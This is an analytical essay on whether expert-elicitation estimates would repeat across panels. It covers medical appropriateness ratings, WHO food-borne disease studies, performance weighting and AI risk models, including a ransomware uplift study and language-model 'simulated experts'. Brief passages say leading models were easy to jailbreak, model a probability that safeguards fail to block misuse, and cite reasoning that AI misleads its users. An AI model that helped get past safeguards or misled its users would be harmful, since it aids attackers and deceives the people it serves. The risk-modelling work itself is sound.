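In the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, doctors rate how a procedure's benefits compare with its risks in different clinical scenarios, on a scale from 1 to 9. Researchers use the ratings to judge whether real patients had operations they should not have had, or missed ones they needed. Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, tested the method on hysterectomy and on coronary revascularisation, which restores blood flow to the heart. For each procedure, they drew three nine-member panels at random from lists of experts nominated by specialist societies.

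| Judgement | Agreement among the three panels | Three-way kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Revascularisation is inappropriate | 94–96% | 0.52 |
| Revascularisation is necessary | 92–93% | 0.83 |
| Hysterectomy is inappropriate | 70–88% | 0.51 |

The first and last rows have almost the same kappa, even though the panels agreed on about 95% of scenarios in the first and 77% in the last. The kappa formula implies that chance alone would have produced about 90% agreement in the first row and 54% in the last. Chance agreement was probably higher in the first row because the panels considered revascularisation inappropriate in only a few scenarios.

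Shekelle and colleagues also applied each panel's criteria to patients who had undergone the operations. The proportion of cases classified as inappropriate varied by 100%, so it could be twice as high under one panel's criteria as under another's. The proportion classified as necessary varied by only 20%. They concluded that the method might be useful for comparing groups of patients but should not be the sole basis for deciding an individual's care.

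When a category is rare, two panels can agree on most cases and still differ twofold in their estimates of how often it occurs. Suppose one panel flags five cases out of 100, and another flags the same five and five more. They agree on 95% of the cases, but their estimates are 5% and 10%. Anyone estimating a rare risk needs to compare these rates.

Categories can hide much larger differences than this. If one panel puts the yearly probability of a disaster at one in a thousand and another at one in a million, both might choose "very unlikely" and be counted as agreeing, although the expected harm differs by a factor of 1,000. Categories can also exaggerate small differences, since estimates of 49% and 51% fall on opposite sides of "more likely than not". A nine-point scale also limits how far one unusual member can move the result, whereas a single ground-motion expert could dominate LLNL's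 mean. The medical studies are good evidence that randomly chosen panels differ, but they cannot show by what factor two panels would differ on a small probability.

### Repeated estimates of food-borne disease and melting ice

Many infections can spread through food, water, animals and other people, and most of the world has little data on how many cases come from each source. In 2013 and 2014, the World Health Organization (WHO) therefore asked experts to estimate each source's share by region, giving a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. The questions covered eleven diarrhoeal diseases, seven other infectious diseases and lead, according to *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*.

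Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, describe 72 experts on 134 panels. Each panel was the group that answered questions about one hazard, either for a single region or for all of them, and the average expert served on about 23. Only 112 of the panels had different sets of members, and many of those differed by just a few people. Aspinall and colleagues therefore warn against treating the panels as independent experiments. Although they introduce their work with questions about validity and reproducibility, they test how well the experts did on calibration questions, and no two separate panels estimated the same quantity.

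WHO later commissioned a new, larger study. *Structured Expert Judgment Findings Informing World Health Organization Foodborne Disease Estimates 2026* (Nane, Hald and colleagues, 2026) reports on 160 experts who covered 40 hazards in 17 regions. Nineteen of those hazards had earlier estimates by the same method. WHO sought people who had not taken part before, and most of the new experts had not. It is one of the largest repeat studies in any field.

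However, the researchers showed the new experts plots of the earlier estimates in the questionnaire and asked whether their view would have been substantially different if they had been on the former panel. The experts may have deferred to those estimates, which could partly explain any agreement between the two panels. Any differences may reflect real changes between 2010 and 2019, the years the two studies described. WHO had also redrawn the regions, so the researchers had to convert the old estimates using population figures to make them comparable.

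WHO's specialist task forces reviewed the experts' results for 29 of the hazards and sent some back as too high, too low or inconsistent with data. Some experts revised their answers and others defended them. Both the original study and the task forces had assumed that food causes all infections with *Listeria*. When experts disputed this assumption, the task force rejected their argument, although it accepted a similar one about the bacteria that cause tuberculosis in cattle. The task forces also removed some outlying answers. A full repeat of this study would therefore need a second review committee as well as a second expert panel.

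The experts' average accuracy score on calibration questions did improve, from 0.003 in the first study to 0.03 in the second. Nane and colleagues credit the training, which the first study lacked. Experts who watched the training videos and also practised on sample questions averaged 0.042, compared with 0.015 for those who only watched the videos. But experts chose how much training to do, and the calibration questions differed from those in the first study, so more diligent experts or easier questions could explain part of the gain.

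Two studies, published in 2013 and 2019, used expert panels to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) lists 10 experts for the first and 20 for the second, so at least half of the second panel was new. The science had also advanced between the studies, so a difference between their estimates could come from new evidence, different experts or both.

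Hemming and colleagues randomly assigned experts to eight groups and asked every group the same questions, so their Great Barrier Reef study was much better designed to separate these causes. A food or climate study could copy this design by splitting its experts at random before showing them any earlier results.

### How the classical method chooses its experts

Both the food and the ice studies used the classical method, which gives more weight to experts who do well on calibration questions. The weights can change the panel's estimate a great deal, so their stability matters.

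The weights depend on two scores. The first is statistical accuracy, the calibration score from the Dutch plume panels. Harkema (2022), in *Is every expert equal?*, sets out the calculation. If $s_i$ is the share of true values that fell into the $i$th of the expert's four intervals and $p_i$ is the share that should have, the mismatch is

$$I(s,p) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}.$$

If the expert's ranges are right, $2mI$ for $m$ questions approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is the probability, under this distribution, of a value at least as large as the observed one.

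Suppose one expert's 90% ranges contain six of ten true values, three on each side of the median, and the other four fall outside, two beyond each end. That expert scores 0.10. A second expert's ranges contain only four, two on each side of the median, with three values beyond each end, for a score of 0.0018. Missing two more values lowers the score by a factor of about 56.

The second score, informativeness, is higher for narrower ranges and changes much more slowly than accuracy. According to Nane and colleagues, doubling it corresponds roughly to halving the width of a 90% range. The analyst multiplies the two scores and makes the weights proportional to the product, so the weights usually depend mainly on accuracy. If the two experts in the example had equally informative ranges, the first would get 98% of the weight. The analyst also normally sets a minimum accuracy, below which experts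 get no weight, choosing the minimum that gives the combined estimate the best score.

Cooke and colleagues reviewed 49 studies with 516 experts and found that only 133 of the experts had an accuracy score above 0.05. The best and worst experts' scores in the same study generally differed by a factor of 10,000 or more.

In the later ice-sheet panel, the experts' weights depended heavily on which calibration questions were included. The panel had 16 such questions, and Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights after leaving out three of them, in each of the 560 possible ways. Eight of the 20 experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to one. The panel's estimate could therefore become that of any one of seven experts, even with everyone's answers about ice unchanged.

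### Whether some experts are really better

If a few questions can decide which experts get the weight, high scores might be mostly luck. The random expert hypothesis is that the differences in score within a panel are entirely luck, due to good and bad days or the choice of questions, and not to some experts being better at judging uncertainty.

To test whether an expert who scores well is skilled or just lucky, researchers create artificial experts by randomly reassigning the panel's answers to each calibration question. The first artificial expert might get Anna's answer to question one, Carlos's answer to question two and Bela's answer to question three. If Anna is really better than her colleagues, shuffling spreads her good answers around the panel and nobody stands out as she did. If she was only lucky, the real panel should look much like the shuffled ones.

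Cooke and colleagues made 1,000 shuffled panels for each of their 49 studies. They compared several features of the real and shuffled panels, including the experts' average accuracy. If the hypothesis were true, the real average would be above the median of the shuffled averages in about half the studies, and above 95% of the shuffled averages in two or three. It was above the median in 42 studies and above 95% of the shuffled averages in 20. The chance of 42 or more would be about two in ten million if the hypothesis were true, so luck cannot explain all the differences.

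They also estimate that rejecting the hypothesis separately for every study would be wrong in about 22% of cases. This figure is only a rough guide, because they get it by averaging p-values, which are not probabilities that a hypothesis is true. Still, on some panels, probably nobody is detectably better than the others.

In a bachelor's thesis at Delft, Harkema repeated the test on 50 studies and grouped them by field. He scored experts by the product of accuracy and informativeness, then compared the best real expert with the best expert in each shuffled panel. One statistical test counts how often the best real expert beat the middle of the shuffled results, and a second also considers by how much.

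| Field | Studies | Real expert above the middle | p-value, by count | p-value, by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 15 | 11 (73%) | 0.059 | 0.039 |
| Policy | 14 | 9 (64%) | 0.21 | 0.069 |
| Science | 21 | 18 (86%) | 0.0007 | 0.00002 |
| All | 50 | 38 (76%) | 0.0002 | 0.000004 |

Harkema required a p-value below 0.025, because unusually low results would also have counted against the hypothesis. He could therefore reject it for science but not for health or policy. The health result is more likely due to having only 15 studies than to health experts being interchangeable. The success rate in health was 73%, nearly the same as the 76% for all the studies together, and the same rate in 60 health studies would have happened by chance only about once in 4,000 times.

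The best expert stood out more in studies with more calibration questions, as expected if the questions measure a real ability, and in studies where the worst expert was very bad. Harkema suggests that performance weighting may work mainly by reducing the influence of poor experts, and less by finding the best one. The later ice-sheet panel fits this idea. Its best expert did better than only 58% of the best shuffled experts, which helps explain why the top-ranked expert changed so easily.

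Real differences in ability among experts can make estimates less repeatable, because one panel may recruit an excellent expert and another may not. If both recruit one, however, performance weighting could bring their estimates closer together. The shuffling tests cannot show which effect is larger, because they use only the calibration questions and do not compare two panels' estimates of an unknown quantity.

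### The case for equal weights

Giving all experts the same weight avoids the need to write good calibration questions, which takes time and a thorough knowledge of the subject. It also prevents one expert from getting all the weight because of a few questions. The panel would then lose the benefit of averaging out individual effects.

The WHO study gives equal weights some support. Across its 505 panels, the equally weighted estimates had an average accuracy score of 0.41. The form of performance weighting that most often had the best overall score averaged 0.35, even though the analysts had chosen its weights using the same questions on which accuracy was scored. Accuracy fell below 0.05 on 8% of panels with equal weights and on 14% with that form of performance weighting. Performance weights also did worse on small panels, and 150 of the 505 panels had only four experts.

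Equal weights achieve this partly by giving wide ranges. When experts disagree, the combined distribution has to cover all their views, and in the WHO study its 90% ranges were about twice as wide as a typical expert's. The performance-weighted ranges were about as narrow as a typical expert's and much better calibrated. The better choice depends on whether a decision-maker worries more about a range that misses the truth or one too wide to use.

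An analyst can accept that some experts are better than others and still doubt that ten questions are enough to identify them. Evidence against the random expert hypothesis is therefore not necessarily evidence against equal weights, although Cooke and colleagues argue that it is, because they take equal weights to assume that experts do not differ. Calculating the weights from one set of questions and testing them on another would settle the matter.

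Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, describe a dispute over how to cross-validate performance weights. Clemen proposed leaving out one calibration question at a time, calculating the weights from the rest, and using them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights performed better in nine of the 14 studies he tried, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies, but no significant difference when they expanded the set to 40.

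Colson and Cooke object that this test is biased against performance weights. Leaving out a question on which an expert did badly raises that expert's score, which gives the expert more influence over the prediction for that question. A few questions can change the weights enough for this to matter. Colson and Cooke also point to large discrepancies between Lin and Cheng's figures and the published ones.

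Their own test uses 80% of the questions to set the weights and the rest to score the result, and averages over all possible splits (45 for ten questions). Performance weights had the higher combined score in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times, and in 42 of the later set of 49 studies.

This is fairly strong evidence, but it depends on using the combined score. In those 49 studies, the equally weighted estimates were better calibrated on the held-out questions, with an average accuracy of 0.54 compared with 0.43. Performance weights had the higher combined score because their narrower ranges more than made up for this when the scores were multiplied. The test also recalculates the weights for every split, so, as Cooke and colleagues acknowledge, it supports the method in general and not the particular weights a panel finally uses. Cooke developed the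 classical method and co-wrote both validation studies, so a test by a sceptical team would be valuable.

"Equal weights" can also mean averaging either the experts' probability distributions or their percentiles. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the distributions keeps both possibilities, but averaging the percentiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Colson and Cooke report that averaging percentiles gave ranges with an accuracy score below 0.05 in 18 of 33 studies.

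The choice affects best estimates too. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) compares methods by their relative error, the distance from the true value divided by the true value. For the same 49 studies, averaging the experts' medians gave a mean relative error of 1,472. Taking the median of the equally weighted distributions reduced it to 3.8, and performance weights reduced it to 2.2. A few very large errors account for the first figure, since one extremely high answer can dominate an average of medians. Two panels that both describe their method as equal weighting could therefore get very different results from similar experts.

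### Whether agreement is a sign of accuracy

Cooke tested the common assumption that agreement among experts is a reason to trust them. The test used 40 panels, each with at least ten experts and ten calibration questions, for a total of 698 experts and more than 10,000 forecasts.

He first looked at whether experts on the same panel tended to be wrong in the same way. For each forecast, he calculated where the true value fell in the expert's distribution. These positions had an average correlation of 0.39 between experts, so when one expert guessed too low, the others were more likely to have done so too. About 40% of the variation in these positions came from differences between questions, and only 8% from differences between experts. A second panel could reveal this shared error only if the error was specific to the first panel and not common to the whole field.

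Cooke then measured agreement in two ways. Under the first, two experts agree on a question if their medians are both above or both below the true value. Panels with more agreement of this kind tended to have less accurate ranges but smaller percentage errors in their best estimates, though neither relationship was strong.

Under the second measure, two experts agree if their 90% ranges both contain the true value or both miss it. Averaged over the 40 panels, this agreement had almost no correlation with an expert's accuracy (−0.08). But the experts who agreed most with their colleagues were more accurate than the others on panels that were accurate overall, and less accurate on inaccurate panels. An analyst would therefore have to know whether a panel was accurate before using agreement to judge its members. Both measures also require the true value, so nobody could calculate them for a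 parameter like the blocking probability $b$.

These results concern agreement within panels. Agreement between separate panels should be somewhat better evidence, since members of one panel cannot persuade members of the other, but the shared errors in Cooke's data suggest it would not be conclusive.

Calibration questions can reveal an error that a second panel would miss. In the 2026 WHO study, all the experts on the parasite *Sarcocystis* did very badly on their calibration questions, and neither equal nor performance weights produced an acceptable score. Nane and colleagues conclude that WHO should treat those estimates as unreliable and re-examine how the study framed the questions. A second panel with the same weaknesses might have given similar estimates and made them look more trustworthy. But good calibration scores are only indirect evidence about the unknown quantities. The WHO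 calibration questions covered subjects such as food supply and child mortality, and an expert who judges those well may still be wrong about how a parasite spreads.

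## What existing AI risk elicitations show about repeatability

After the malware pilot, SaferAI ran a larger elicitation on ransomware. It used a fuller version of the IDEA protocol and covered a whole risk model instead of a single number, but all its human experts sat on one panel. Researchers have since rerun both studies with simulated panels, in which instances of a language model play the experts. Separate surveys on biological risk have put the same questions to specialists and to generalist forecasters. None of this is a second human panel of the same kind, but it gives some idea of which estimates would be hardest to repeat.

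### Nine experts on one ransomware scenario

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of them. In that scenario, mid-level criminals break into a small company through software exposed to the internet, copy and encrypt its data, and demand a ransom.

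Nine cybersecurity experts estimated ten parameters, including the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes per year, the chance that particular steps succeed, and the cost of the ransom and recovery. For each parameter, they received a baseline value that assumed AI gave attackers no real help, then estimated the value at five levels of AI capability. Each level was described by the hardest benchmark task the AI system could solve, taken from either Cybench or BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay outsiders to find them.

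Each expert therefore gave 50 estimates in each of two rounds, with an online workshop in between.

The experts differed far more on numbers of attackers, numbers of attempts and damages than on probabilities. Disagreement about these quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. Murray and colleagues note that this may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. If a step already succeeds 30% of the time, no expert can raise it by more than a factor of about 3.3, but an expert can easily imagine ten times as many attackers. Two panels could therefore agree closely on every probability and still disagree widely about total risk.

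The total is also sensitive to individual experts, because each run of the simulation takes all its numbers from one expert. As in the seismic studies, a single very high contribution can dominate the mean. The mean of the human results was above the 75th percentile. One expert may have caused this, or several may have given ranges with long upper tails. If it was one expert, a second panel without a similar expert might produce a much lower mean.

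The experts' stated ranges only partly indicated how far their best guesses were from the group mean. For each expert, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the width of the ranges and that distance. An expert who gives wide ranges when far from the group mean and narrow ones when close to it scores near 1. The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8, averaging 0.38, so some experts were almost as confident when far from the group mean as when close to it. They may have been right, since the group mean can be wrong, but their ranges would have been little help in predicting another panel's estimates.

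### The missing safeguard factor

The ransomware model has no parameter for safeguards. Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers had full access to the AI system's capabilities, because even the leading models were easy to jailbreak. They suggest that a later version could include the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access as a multiplier, and they expect this factor to matter more as safeguards improve.

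Adding it would take some care. Criminals already run ransomware attacks without AI, so perfect safeguards would return the harm to its baseline and not to zero. If $R_0$ is the baseline harm and $R_A$ the harm with unrestricted AI, the expected harm with a blocking probability $b$ is roughly

$$R = R_0 + (1-b)(R_A - R_0).$$

If $R_0$ is $100 million and $R_A$ is $300 million, panels that put $b$ at 90% and 95% get totals of $120 million and $110 million. These totals differ by only 9%, although the harm due to AI differs by a factor of two.

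The wording could matter even more. In the baseline, each attacker makes 200 attempts a year. If safeguards independently fail on one attempt in ten, an attacker is almost certain to get past them at least once in 200 attempts. Two panels that agree about the safeguards might therefore put the chance of access at 10% and nearly 100%, because the first estimated it per attempt and the second per attacker over a year.

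### What one panel leaves unknown

The ransomware data's nine answers to the same question are enough to estimate how much individual experts differ, but they contain no information about the panel effect. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 18 points (an invented figure), the standard deviation of the panel's mean would be 6 points without a panel effect, and 18 points with an effect as large as the malware pilot's Pickle Jail estimates implied.

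Resampling can give part of the answer. In their reanalysis of the study, Lorenz and Fritz put intervals around the human medians with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws nine experts from the original nine, allowing repeats, and recalculates the median each time. This indicates how much the result depends on having these nine people rather than nine others like them. But the bootstrap treats their answers as independent, and the experts gave their final answers after a shared workshop. The ransomware study's first answers suit this method better, because the experts gave all of them before they met. Even so, resampling cannot show how the final answers might have changed if someone had made a different argument in the workshop.

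The other eight scenarios had no human uplift panels. Murray and colleagues used a simulated panel instead, and one cybersecurity expert checked its estimates for implausible values. The ransomware scenario, which had both kinds of panel, is therefore the only direct check on the simulated estimates used in the rest of the study.

### How the simulated panel compared with the humans

The simulated panel consisted of five instances of Claude Sonnet 4.5, each assigned the role of a different kind of security expert. They gave one round of estimates because a second round had not improved the results much in early tests.

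The simulated panel's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damages were often lower, by up to 70%. The difference in total risk was larger still, and the human panel's estimate of the increase due to AI was sometimes more than ten times the simulated panel's.

Two of the larger differences are enough to produce a gap of this size. If the simulated panel's figures for two quantities are 70% lower and everything else is equal, its total is $0.3 \times 0.3 = 9\%$ of the human total.

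For two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the simulated panel's estimates implied that 2025 AI systems reduced the risk below the baseline. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the reasons the simulated experts gave, such as the AI misleading its users and slowing them down. But the simulated experts also tended to replace wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, which lowers the mean.

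The study's formula for the mean of such a quantity shows how:

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + c}{6}$$

where $a$ and $c$ are the lowest and highest possible values and $m$ is the most likely one. With invented baseline values of 1, 2 and 30, the mean is 6.5. An expert who thinks AI helps attackers slightly might raise the most likely value to 2.2 but give a range of only 1.5 to 3. The mean falls to 2.2. LLNL's mean hazard fell for a similar reason in its second earthquake elicitation.

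### Three human studies rerun with language models

Lorenz and Fritz went further and reran three human studies with simulated panels: the malware pilot, the ransomware study, and the later of the two ice-sheet elicitations. Each panel had five instances of the same model with different roles, such as malware engineer or compliance officer. Another instance acted as mediator and summarised their answers without attributing them, and the five could then revise their answers. Lorenz and Fritz ran separate panels on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1.

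On the malware questions, the GPT-5.1 panel was an average of 5.0 percentage points from Group A, and the Opus panel was 12.8 points away. Lorenz and Fritz note that GPT-5.1 was closer to Group A than Group B was, since the two human groups were 16.6 points apart. They don't report either panel's distance from Group B, but GPT-5.1's must average at least 11.6 points (16.6 minus 5.0). Opus generally gave higher estimates than Group A, and Group A's were higher than Group B's on every challenge. If Opus was higher than Group A on all five, its average distance from Group B was about 29 points (12.8 plus 16.6).

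How well the simulated panels did therefore depends on which human group serves as the reference. If only Group B had met, GPT-5.1 would have seemed to overestimate the risk considerably. There is no independent reason to think Group A was right, so its closeness to GPT-5.1 isn't good evidence that either was right.

On the ransomware questions, both simulated panels' median probabilities were close to the human medians, but their median counts were not. The table gives the final medians for an AI system that can solve the hardest benchmark task. The last row is the product of the two medians, which is only a rough guide to each panel's view of the total number of attacks.

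| | Baseline | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 27 | 175 | 30 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 310 | 900 | 400 |
| Attempts per year in total | 2,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 | 12,000 |

GPT-5.1's estimate was close to the humans' here, while Opus's implied 13 times as many attacks. The models' reasons do not explain the difference, because both listed the same limits on the growth of ransomware, including law enforcement and a saturated market. GPT-5.1 estimated that these would hold the number of attackers to about three times the baseline, while Opus estimated about 18 times. The pipe-break panel also produced very different numbers from similar reasoning.

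The ice-sheet panels estimated how much melting would raise the sea level under low and high warming. For 2050 under high warming, both models gave a median of about 65 mm, roughly half the human median of 120 mm. For 2300, GPT-5.1's median was still near half the human figure, but Opus's had reached it, so the two models were a factor of 2.6 apart. Lorenz and Fritz describe the simulated panels as close to the humans in the near term and further away at long horizons. That is true in millimetres, but GPT-5.1's ratio to the human median hardly changed. The human study was published in 2019, before the models' training data ends, so that data may include its results.

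### A gap that came from the wording

One disagreement between human and simulated experts on the ransomware questions came from their different starting figures. The question sheet gave the experts two baseline facts, that victims pay in 30% of successful attacks and that those who pay hand over $550,000 on average. The experts then had to estimate the mean ransom across all successful attacks. The human experts started from $550,000, but four of the five simulated experts on each panel started from 30% of that, or $165,000.

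Lorenz and Fritz found this by reading the models' reasoning. They reworded the question to make clear it was about the amount paid by victims who do pay, and when they reran it, every simulated expert started within 6% of $550,000. GPT-5.1's final medians were within 6% of the human medians at all five capability levels. Opus's final medians started close to the human ones but rose to 1.7 times the human median at the top level.

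The simulated experts' first reading wasn't obviously a mistake. If a risk model applies the payment rate in a separate step, using an answer of $165,000 would count the rate twice. If it doesn't, $550,000 is 3.3 times too high. Lorenz and Fritz treat the human reading as the intended one, but a second human panel could easily have chosen the other. The two panels' estimates would then have differed by a factor of 3.3 even if they agreed about ransomware. The agreement after the rewording is also weaker evidence than agreement on the first attempt would have been, because the researchers already knew the humans' answers.

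Feedback made the problem worse for Opus. The one Opus expert who had started from $550,000 decided its estimate was an outlier and cut it from $575,000 to $275,000. The corresponding GPT-5.1 expert kept its estimate and suggested that the others were mixing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment. A mediator who reports only that one estimate is "notably higher" may push an expert to give up the intended reading, which would make the panel look more united.

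### Why rerunning one model understates disagreement

Lorenz and Fritz measured how much the roles and the underlying model each mattered on the ransomware questions.

| Difference in estimates per question | First round | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, different roles | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Same role, different models | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

Giving a model a different role changed its first answer half as much as switching to another model did. After feedback, the roles barely mattered, but the models' answers were almost as far apart as before. This makes sense because each simulated expert had seen only answers from other instances of the same model.

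The difference between two panels' estimates doesn't show an error they share, and two runs of the same model share all the errors peculiar to that model. Someone who reran GPT-5.1 many times could get nearly identical answers and conclude that the estimate was very repeatable, even if a different model would consistently have given another answer. Adding more instances doesn't help either. When Lorenz and Fritz increased the GPT-5.1 ice-sheet panel from five members to 14 and compared it with the full human panel, the medians and ranges were almost the same as in the comparison with panels of five.

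Two human panels have different members, who trained in different places and have seen different attacks, so the corresponding errors don't cancel in this way. The spread of individual answers reflects this. On Lorenz and Fritz's measure, it was 0.73 among the human ransomware experts in the first round, compared with 0.49 for the Opus panel and 0.10 for GPT-5.1. After feedback, the figures were 0.55, 0.19 and 0.08. Repeating a GPT-5.1 panel is therefore closer to asking one person again than to recruiting new experts.

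Using several models restores some of the missing variation, but not necessarily the right amount. The two models' estimates of the number of attackers differed by a factor of 6.5, and a second human panel might well have differed less from the first. On probabilities, the human panels could have differed more than the two models did, given how far apart the pilot's groups were. Different models also learn from much of the same text, so they may share errors that human specialists don't.

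### The case for simulated panels

Lorenz and Fritz mostly want simulated panels for estimates that would otherwise not exist, because human panels are too slow and expensive for a model with hundreds of parameters. They also value being able to change one thing at a time. An analyst can remove a piece of evidence, reword a question or switch models and see how the estimate changes, whereas a human panel cannot forget its first discussion. The ransom question is a convincing example, since an analyst could use the same method to find ambiguous wording in a question before any human experts see it.

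To test accuracy, they asked simulated panels to predict an AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark, given descriptions of the agents and the other agents' scores. GPT-5.1's and Opus's predictions correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98, with average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 points. Guessing the average of the other agents' scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, most of this accuracy disappeared, so the models were using the evidence and not just guessing a plausible number.

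This is good evidence that language models can place a new agent among similar ones. Estimating how many more criminals would take up ransomware is a different task, because there are no known answers above and below the unknown one. On one of the benchmarks, the panels did worst when the new agent had outperformed all the others they had seen, and risk models often need this kind of extrapolation.

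Another experiment showed that a simulated panel's estimates can change in response to new evidence. Lorenz and Fritz gave the GPT-5.1 ice-sheet panel measurements from after 2018, which differed from the earlier trend by only a few tenths of a millimetre. The panel's medians fell by 11% to 28%, and the median for 2300 under high warming fell from 1,178 to 941 mm. The experiment did not show whether a fall of this size was justified, and Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that it was.

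They also don't claim that the final spread of a simulated panel is a good measure of uncertainty. They recommend looking at the spread before feedback and at the disagreement between models. That is a sensible way to decide which estimates need more scrutiny, but it doesn't show how far apart two human panels would be.

### Experts and forecasters on biological risk

In its biosecurity study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters the same questions about a human-caused epidemic in 2028, so the study compared two kinds of people rather than two similar panels. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full version of the study, reports that the median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached any of several capabilities. The Institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar.

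Similar answers from such different groups are encouraging, particularly since they have often disagreed before. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* (Williams) reports that superforecasters in an earlier forecasting tournament generally expected less catastrophic biological risk than experts did. The exception was natural pathogens, where the medians were 1% for superforecasters and 0.85% for experts.

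Two groups' estimates can seem similar and still differ in a way that matters for safeguards. If AI could help half of non-experts make influenza, but safeguards and DNA screening were in place, the median expert's estimate was 0.4%, which is 0.1 points above the 0.3% baseline. If another group had answered 0.5%, most people would call the two answers similar, but the remaining AI-related risk would be twice as large.

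A later survey by Parry and colleagues collected forecasts that could be checked against the results of a trial. Before the trial, which tested how well novices could do laboratory work, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices would complete the three main tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% |
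| Virologists, median | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' estimate for novices with language models was 2.5 times the superforecasters', so a risk model that used this number would have depended heavily on which group was asked. But the medians imply that the virologists expected language models to add about 10 points and the superforecasters about 8, so the groups disagreed mostly about how well novices would do without them. The groups were small, and none of the differences Parry and colleagues tested was significant at the usual 5% level.

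The same survey also included a question close to the earlier one about an epidemic. The definition was slightly broader, since it also covered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, and the 77 respondents included both experts and superforecasters. Their median was again 0.3%, even though the middle half of individual answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

A third survey probably wouldn't match this closely. If answers in both groups were roughly normally distributed on a log scale with this much spread, the medians of independent samples of 46 and 77 people would typically differ by about a factor of two. The exact match may be due to luck or to people choosing round numbers. Some respondents may also have taken part in the first survey or read about its results. Still, the median of many people's answers can be fairly stable even when individuals disagree enormously,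 which is a good reason to prefer a large panel if its members answer separately.

GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates yearly deaths from epidemics caused by lone attackers. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave similar medians, with great uncertainty. Because they had seen the author's reasoning, their agreement is weaker evidence than similar estimates from people who had started from the question alone.

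In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed a much larger panel of 272 experts over three rounds about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years without new mitigations, but only five risks were above 10% with "pragmatic mitigations". However, the experts answered as one panel and saw one another's responses between rounds. Even with this many experts, the 95% interval for the most severe risk, AI with dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%), doesn't reflect how much the estimate might have changed if the discussion had gone differently.

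## How to design a repeat panel for an AI safeguard model

Groups of experts on AI risk disagree so much that even human panels' estimates are an uncertain baseline, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop about the field's technical foundations. A repeat panel can measure this uncertainty for one risk model at a time, as long as the analysts limit what could explain a difference between panels.

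A small model of AI safeguards is enough to show the procedure. The expected yearly harm is

$$R = a \times f \times p \times D$$

where $a$ is the number of misuse attempts per year, $f$ is the probability that the safeguards fail to stop an attempt (so $f = 1-b$), $p$ is the probability that an attempt succeeds once they have failed, and $D$ is the harm from a success.

Suppose a first panel has estimated 20 attempts a year, a 10% chance of failure, a 5% chance of success and $100 million of harm. That comes to one successful attack every ten years and an expected $10 million of harm a year. (All the panel estimates for this model are invented.)

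Clymer and colleagues have a more detailed model, in which experts estimate the number of attempts, the harm, and how an attacker's chance of success grows with the time invested. Safeguards make each harmful request take longer, so an attacker with limited patience achieves less. Clymer and colleagues call this a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". A repeat panel could test any of its expert inputs in the same way.

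### Choosing which estimates to repeat

Repeating every estimate in a large risk model would exhaust the experts, so the analysts should start by working out which differences between panels would change the total most. If different panels' estimates of parameter $i$ have a standard deviation of $\sigma_i$ in natural logarithms, and $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between panels' estimates of parameters $i$ and $j$, then

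$$\operatorname{Var}(\ln R) = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} r_{ij}\,\sigma_i\sigma_j.$$

The table applies this to the safeguard model, assuming for now that all the correlations are zero.

| Parameter | Panel standard deviation (logs) | As a factor | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1.0 | 2.7 | 45% |
| Safeguards fail | 0.7 | 2.0 | 22% |
| Success after failure | 0.3 | 1.3 | 4% |
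| Harm | 0.8 | 2.2 | 29% |
| Total | 1.5 | 4.4 | 100% |

A panel whose total is one standard deviation above the consensus would put the risk at 4.4 times the consensus figure. If better data settled the chance of success after failure, this factor would fall only to 4.3. Settling the number of attempts would reduce it to 3.0.

The analysts have to guess the standard deviations at this stage. In the malware pilot, the two groups typically differed by a factor of 1.5 on probabilities and 3.3 on uplifts. If that pair was typical, the panel standard deviations would be about 0.4 and 1.1.

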